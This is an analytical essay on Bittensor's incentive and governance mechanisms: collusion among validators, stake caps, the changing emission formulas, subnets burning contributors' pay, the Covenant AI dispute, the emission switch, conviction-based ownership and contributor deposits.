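Preventing pairs from colluding is much harder than preventing individuals from lying. Suppose a rule is impartial and no two people can ever raise their combined chance of winning by changing their votes. If Ann's vote could affect Bob's chance, there would be some situation in which her honest vote hurt him and a false one helped. Her own chance would stay the same because the rule is impartial, so the pair would gain if she lied. Ann's vote therefore can't affect Bob's chance, and the same is true of every other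 pair. Only a rule that ignores all the votes meets both conditions. It could draw the winner by lot, but on a subnet with 256 participants it would pick the best one once in 256 times.

Paying people separately for accurate ratings avoids this result, but those payments can use up most of the budget, as in the earlier example from Carvalho and Larson. Olckers and Walsh note that most models assume people care only about their own prize, although studies of real groups often find favoritism. In one study, entrepreneurs competing for loans rated friends and family more favorably. On a network where one person can hold many keys, a rater may be favoring another of their own keys.

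### What partial defenses achieve

Random assignment makes it harder for contributors to arrange which validators will judge them. The table shows how often a cartel would hold a majority on a randomly drawn panel, assuming the chance of drawing a cartel member equals the cartel's share of the pool.

| Cartel's share of the pool | Panel of 3 | Panel of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 40% | 35% | 13% |
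| 60% | 65% | 87% |

Larger panels help only while the cartel is in the minority. Random assignment doesn't stop a public bribe, because the offer can apply to whoever gets drawn. Dividing people into groups that judge each other is also limited, because one person can hold keys in more than one group. If the network assigns keys to two groups at random, someone with five keys has a 94% chance of having at least one in each.

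Choosing judges for their expertise reduces the pool further. Ito and Tanaka assign judges at random but favor people whose accepted work is relevant to the new item and widely cited. They acknowledge that such a small group of similar judges would be more vulnerable to collusion if it voted with staked tokens.

Secret ballots make votes harder to sell, because a buyer can't tell whether the seller voted as agreed. UMA and Bittensor keep votes secret only until everyone has voted, which doesn't stop a briber who pays after the votes are revealed. Permanent secrecy would be difficult to combine with slashing or paying for agreement, since each voter's gain or loss would reveal how they voted. A network could pay everyone the same amount, but then voters would have no financial reason to check the work.

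To protect against large holders, Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's voting weight at the 88th percentile of stake. On a subnet with 256 wallets, about 31 wallets would then have equal weight. When they applied the cap to past data, the median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1% or 2% to about 20% in daily, weekly and monthly snapshots. Formulas that give each additional token less weight improved security only two- to threefold.

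These calculations assume that holders would leave their tokens where they were. If the cap is 1,000 tokens and someone holds 30,000 in one wallet, only 1,000 count, but all 30,000 count if the holder splits them evenly across 30 wallets. The additional large wallets may also raise the 88th percentile, and with it the cap.

Formulas that reduce the weight of large stakes make it even more attractive to split a stake across wallets. If voting weight is the square root of stake, 10,000 tokens in one wallet have a weight of 100. The same tokens divided evenly among 100 wallets have a combined weight of 1,000.

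Entry fees and the limited number of places make splitting more expensive on Bittensor. But unless the fee had risen sharply, 30 places would cost little compared with a stake large enough to control a subnet. Under a cap, large validators who keep their stake under one public name would lose influence to those who secretly split theirs among many. A cap would work as intended only if the network knew which wallets share an owner.

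## Self-dealing subnets and penalties decided by people

An owner with several wallets can also exploit the way Bittensor divides new TAO among subnets. Each subnet pays its participants in its own token, at a rate that doesn't depend on this division. A subnet's share of the new TAO goes into its trading pool, where participants can exchange their tokens for TAO. A larger share supports the token's value, so it benefits an owner who holds many tokens even if nobody on the subnet does useful work.

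Until February 2025, the 64 validators with the most stake set the shares. Gaspar (2026) writes in *State of Bittensor* that a much smaller group effectively made the decision, and that a fixed set of validators would have struggled to evaluate a growing number of subnets. Bittensor then switched to a formula based on trading, and has since changed the formula several times.

### Price, inflow and price again

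The first formula gave each subnet a share in proportion to its token's average price. Investors were supposed to bid up the tokens of useful subnets. But an inactive subnet kept its share as long as its holders didn't sell, and the upgrade that introduced the formula had also ended the removal of weak subnets, according to Taostats' *Subnet Deregistration Proposal*. Learn Bittensor's *Subnet Deregistration* counted about 30 to 40 inactive subnets still drawing emission. Bittensor brought removal back in September 2025. When all 128 places are full, a new subnet now replaces the one with the lowest average token price, though subnets are protected for their first four months.

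In November 2025, Bittensor began using net inflow instead of price to set subnets' emissions, under a rule called TaoFlow. The chain counted the TAO that people paid for a subnet's tokens, subtracted what they withdrew, and averaged the result over about 87 days. Under the plan described in TAO Times' *Proposed Emissions Changes*, a subnet that lost more TAO than it attracted would get no emissions.

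Owners could create inflow by buying their own subnets' tokens. In the best-known case, the owner of subnet 104 made small purchases to trigger emission, according to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor's Governance Evolution Matters*. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* describes a more profitable cycle for an owner with several subnets. The owner bought one subnet's tokens, collected the extra emission, sold the tokens, and moved the money to the next subnet while the first one's average recovered. This was profitable because emission can't fall below zero, so selling could at most stop emission to a subnet the owner had temporarily left.

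Bittensor revised TaoFlow in May 2026 and dropped it in June. Emission now follows average prices again, with a penalty for subnets that withhold contributors' pay. Learn Bittensor's *Emission* gives the share of subnet i as

share(i) = p(i) × (1 − b(i)) / (sum of p(j) × (1 − b(j)) over all eligible subnets)

Here p is the average price and b is the fraction of contributors' pay that the subnet burned in the latest cycle. When validators assign pay to a key belonging to the subnet's owner, the chain withholds those tokens, and they count as burned.

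TAO Daily reports that the return to price-based emission ends the buying cycle. A purchase and a sale now have equal and opposite effects, so moving money from subnet to subnet no longer brings an advantage. But an owner who buys their own subnet's tokens still raises its average price, and therefore its emission, for as long as they hold them.

The June formula also favored young subnets. Bittensor removed that factor in July because it put older ones at a disadvantage, as Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains. Later that month Bittensor took aim at idle subnets. According to Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026), a place on the network cost about 1,300 TAO, partly because even an unused subnet earned an income. The chain now sorts subnets by demand, which is the share from the formula above, and walks down the list until it has covered 61% of the total. The demand share at that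 point is the bar, θ. The chain multiplies each subnet's demand share s by

gate(s) = s³ / (s³ + θ³)

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, a subnet with twice the bar's demand keeps 89% of its share, one exactly at the bar keeps 50%, and one with half the bar's demand keeps 11%. Bittensor applied the gate to a snapshot of July prices. The 94 subnets below the bar went from 38.4% of emission to 12.5%, and the top eight went from 32.8% to 52.7%.

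The gate treats an idle subnet the same as a small one that does good work if their token prices are equal. It also increases the reward for subnet owners who buy their own token. Bittensor calculates that a subnet slightly below the bar gains about 26% more emission if its demand grows by 10%, and calls growth near the bar "the best-paid move on the network". An owner can create that growth by buying tokens, although price averaging means they have to hold them for a while.

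### Subnets that paid their contributors nothing

TaoFlow gave subnet owners a reason to stop paying contributors. A subnet that issues one token per block sets aside about 2,950 tokens a day for contributors. If each token is worth 0.02 TAO and contributors sell them all, up to 59 TAO leaves the pool every day, and TaoFlow would have counted that outflow against the subnet. Burning those tokens instead prevented the sales and, before June 2026, didn't reduce the subnet's share of new TAO.

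On April 16, 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets burned at least 99% of their contributors' pay, and only 20 burned none, according to Taostats data cited by Gaspar. He asks how contributors to those 67 subnets earn anything, and whether Bittensor was overpaying to begin with. Gaspar owns a company that supplies data on subnets and would benefit from more interest in them, so his doubts are more credible.

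Some subnets had better reasons than others for burning contributors' pay, but the burn rate on the chain doesn't show the reason. Templar burned 95% to 100% of contributors' pay after it finished training Covenant-72B, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*. The commentator Travis Millott pointed to Bitcast, which burns heavily because it offsets emission with revenue. An owner may also want to avoid flooding the market with new tokens, and validators may burn the pay on a subnet whose mechanism they consider fake. Other owners had nothing for contributors to do.

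Since June, a subnet that burns all of its contributors' pay gets no new TAO. On July 27, 35 subnets burned all of it and 32 burned part of it, according to Taostats' *The emission gate (spec 440)* (2026). That leaves about 60 that burned nothing, three times as many as in April.

Some of these subnets may have started paying real contributors, but the count isn't enough to tell. The chain records pay as burned only if it goes to a key that belongs to the subnet's owner. An owner who holds most of the subnet's stake can instead have the scores favor a contributor key registered under a separate wallet. If two subnets have the same token price and neither does any work, one that burns all its pay gets no TAO, while one that secretly pays its owner gets a full share. The formula therefore gives owners a reason to withhold pay secretly rather than openly.

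### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI ran three of Bittensor's 15 most valuable subnets, including Templar. On April 9, 2026, its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the network. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accuses Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network alone. Three people, called the triumvirate, jointly hold the keys that approve upgrades, but Dare says that Steeves effectively controls this group and makes changes whenever he likes. Dare also accuses Steeves of suspending emission to Covenant's subnets, taking away its moderation rights on Discord, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure it.

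TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. Covenant sold all its subnet tokens, and their prices dropped by as much as 40% almost at once, according to Gaspar.

Steeves replied the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He said he had sold some tokens of Covenant's subnets because the subnets weren't running and burned nearly all their pay. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected emission as anyone else's would. He admitted he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism, but denied removing Dare as a moderator. He said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

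The two accounts of emission may describe the same events. Under TaoFlow, selling a subnet's tokens reduced its emission, so a large holder could cut a subnet's income by selling, without any special authority. Templar's burning was also real. Gaspar considers many of the allegations dispelled. He also says that AI wrote Covenant's statement, but that doesn't affect whether the statement was true.

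Steeves left the more important question unanswered. In June he wrote that Bittensor is intentionally not fully decentralized yet and may need another 18 months, according to TAO Daily's *A Lot Has Been Happening in Bittensor Lately, Let's Unpack Them*. That amounts to conceding that the network's founders still hold powers participants can't overrule, though not that one person controls it.

### The emission switch

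Six weeks after denying that he could suspend emission, Steeves announced that Bittensor would start doing so. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* lists four targets, with each case to be decided individually:

- subnets that had burned all their pay for a long time and had no plan to start work
- subnets with no code, whose owners used their stake to pay their own keys
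- abandoned subnets, or ones whose owners had never come forward
- subnets that exploited TaoFlow, such as subnet 104

Steeves called this a temporary measure until the network had a voting system, due that summer. The first operation was scheduled for May 26. The day before, Steeves proposed a code change under his GitHub name, unconst. *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (unconst, 2026) would remove subnet owners' access to the emission switch and reserve it for the triumvirate.

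The clearest record of what followed is a list dated June 22. TAO Daily reports that it names 57 subnets that lost their emission because they had no working code or paid no contributors. The Opentensor Foundation called this the start of a weekly review and offered to restore subnets case by case. The list gives one reason for the whole group, so outsiders can't check which fault applied to which subnet. Subnet 104 isn't on the list, although the foundation may have dealt with it earlier. Ridges is on it, even though Gaspar had found in May that it was one of the three subnets most widely held by large investors. Those investors evidently hadn't noticed a problem or didn't consider it one.

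Blocking a subnet takes nothing from anyone's wallet. Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled* explains that contributors, validators and the owner continue to receive subnet tokens, but no new TAO enters the pool. The owner can keep collecting tokens and selling them for the TAO already in the pool, though each sale lowers the price. The penalty is a forfeited reward for the subnet as a whole, and it also hurts investors who had no part in the misconduct.

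According to the same page, the triumvirate can do more than block bad actors. The switch is off for every new subnet until the triumvirate turns it on. Anyone who pays the fee can still open a subnet, but the subnet can't earn a share of new TAO unless the triumvirate approves it.

### Making owners replaceable

On the night Covenant left, Steeves promised "lock-based subnet ownership". Bittensor's *Conviction staking* describes the problem as a silent exit, in which an owner gradually sells their tokens while outsiders continue to invest. Covenant's exit was sudden rather than gradual, but its investors also had no warning.

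Under the new system, token holders can lock a subnet's tokens in support of a key, which then builds up a score called conviction. After t days, a permanent lock is worth

conviction = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

It reaches 63% of the locked amount after 43 days and 86% after 86 days. Holders can also choose a lock that releases the tokens gradually, about a fifth in the first month and 63% within 130 days. An owner who has locked their tokens this way can't sell them all overnight, and investors can see the lock shrinking. But locking is optional, and owners can sell unlocked tokens, as Covenant did.

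Conviction started in late May as a signal with no consequences, according to TAO Daily's *Conviction is live. Here's how to track which subnets are locking up*. Since July it has determined who owns a subnet. Once a subnet is a year old and its lockers' combined conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, ownership and the owner's share of emission pass to the key with the most conviction.

Bittensor had to correct this rule twice in August. The first upgrade stopped counting tokens that the protocol owned or had burned. This made the accounts more accurate but accidentally lowered the threshold, so a takeover required fewer tokens. The second correction, described in Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026), also fixed an older flaw. The threshold had applied to everyone's combined total, so an owner's defensive lock helped a challenger reach it. If the owner had 4.5%, a challenger 4.6%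 and a third party 1%, the total was 10.1% and the challenger won. The winning key must now exceed 18% by itself, though several backers can lock tokens to the same key.

Bittensor estimated the cost of a takeover on each of the 88 subnets that were old enough. The median cost rose from 1,765 to 3,915 TAO, or about $736,000 at the July price, and the number of subnets that would cost less than 1,000 TAO to take over fell from 23 to 5. A challenger must lock more than 18% of the eligible tokens, because conviction never quite reaches the locked amount. By the formula, a challenger who locks 20% passes the threshold in 99 days, and one who locks 25% passes it in 55.

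The owner's locks count in full immediately, so an owner who is watching and has enough tokens can always stay ahead. In August, the owner's key led on every eligible subnet. Conviction can replace an owner who has sold their tokens or stopped paying attention, but it offers little protection against one who pays themselves with the subnet's emission, because they can lock those tokens to keep control. It also measures wealth and patience, not whether the challenger would run the subnet better. TAO Daily's *The Joint Analysis That Could Reshape Conviction Before Its Next Layer Ships* adds that a takeover would alienate the many holders who had invested in the original team, and that the ousted team could rebuild its open-source project on another subnet.

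### A deposit that earnings release

In May, Steeves had also promised slashing tools. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, they would arrive in June and let owners punish contributors for bad behavior over longer periods. Owners did gain the ability to lengthen the payment cycle, the first part of the plan. But Bittensor's list of upgrades from July onward, including planned ones, includes no slashing tool. According to its guide to deposits, "the chain never adjudicates miner behavior".

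The closest thing that arrived was the optional deposit for contributors, introduced in July. The subnet's owner chooses the share p of the entry price T that the chain locks, up to 95%, and the rate k at which earnings release it. A contributor who has earned E gets back k·E of the deposit, up to the whole of p·T. If validators then stop scoring the contributor for good, its overall profit, ignoring computing costs and changes in the token's price, is

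E + min(k·E, p·T) − T

Bittensor applies this to the trading subnet where a contributor pays 10 TAO to enter and earns 80 TAO before its strategy collapses. With p = 90% and k = 0.2, the contributor breaks even after earning about 8.3 TAO and recovers its full 9 TAO deposit after earning 45 TAO, long before the collapse. Bittensor's own figures therefore contradict its conclusion that the deposit makes hidden risk expensive.

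| Entry price | Treatment of the entry price | Profit after earning 80 TAO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 TAO | all burned | 70 TAO |
| 10 TAO | 90% locked, k = 0.2 | 79 TAO |
| 96 TAO | 90% locked, k = 0.2 | 0 |

Locking part of a fee never deters cheating more than burning all of it, because a cheater may get some of it back. But honest contributors can also get the locked part back, so a subnet can charge a much higher fee. Taostats' *Miner collateral* gives this as the purpose of the design. If the fee were 96 TAO, an honest contributor would permanently lose only 9.6 TAO but would have to earn 432 TAO to recover the rest.

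Contributors can also set a floor, an amount of the deposit that earnings don't release, and validators can refuse to score anyone whose deposit is too small. This works better against slow frauds, because that amount stays at risk however much the contributor has earned. It depends on validators checking the deposits, since the contributor can remove the floor at any time.

Freezing a contributor's deposit requires validators with more than half of the subnet's stake to score the contributor at zero, so no single official can do it. A cartel with that much stake can also freeze an honest contributor's deposit. Bittensor points out that nobody receives the frozen tokens, so validators earn no bounty for banning people. But the banned contributor's share of the pay goes to the other contributors, so a validator that secretly owns one of them still gains.

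A banned contributor can recover the deposit in two ways without being forgiven. Income from validating also releases the deposit, so a key that both contributes and validates may continue to unlock its tokens. If the subnet closes, the chain converts everyone's tokens, including frozen ones, to TAO and pays out the proceeds, so even a cheat who helped ruin the subnet gets back whatever the tokens are still worth.

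Some subnets had gone further on their own. Lium, which rents out graphics processors, describes a contract in which suppliers deposit TAO for each machine. Validators test the machines, but one person, the subnet's owner, acts as trustee and has the final authority to slash a deposit or refuse to return it.

### Who should decide

The case for human judgment is strong here because honest and dishonest subnets can look identical on the chain. A subnet that burns all its pay may be dead or between training runs. If one key collects all the pay, the owner may be paying themselves, or the subnet may be running a contest with a single winner, as Millott notes. Someone who reads the code and talks to the team can often tell these cases apart, which a fixed rule can't do. Owners can also study a fixed rule and adapt to it, as they did with each emission formula. TAO Daily calls trying to measure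 good mining on the chain a fool's errand, and Bittensor leaves the task to validators, with the triumvirate as a backup.

Having validators impose penalties is the less centralized option. Bittensor's *Code of conduct* asks them to act as "burn police" by burning contributors' pay on subnets that behave badly. It advises an accused owner to answer specific claims, publish evidence or a fix, and request a new evaluation. But validators have little reason to burn pay, because they earn the subnet's token, and burning reduces the subnet's emission, which can lower the token's price. They also can't outvote an owner who holds most of the subnet's stake.

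The triumvirate doesn't have these problems, and it can reverse a mistake by turning the switch back on. Until it does, the blocked subnet loses emission it may never recover, and its token may lose value. Millott supported the four criteria in principle but objected that nobody could restrain the people applying them. He also argued that it might have been better to leave the abuse visible, which would have kept up the pressure to repair the formula. Similar objections about process came up in June, when Bittensor changed how much investors receive if a subnet closes. Critics quoted in TAO Daily's *No More Free Lunch on Failed Subnets* asked who had made the decision and why there had been no vote.

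Millott suggested that the power to stop emission expire at a fixed block, which would have set a deadline for the voting system meant to replace it. That system isn't on Bittensor's list of upgrades since July, and there is no expiry date in Bittensor's documentation for the switch.
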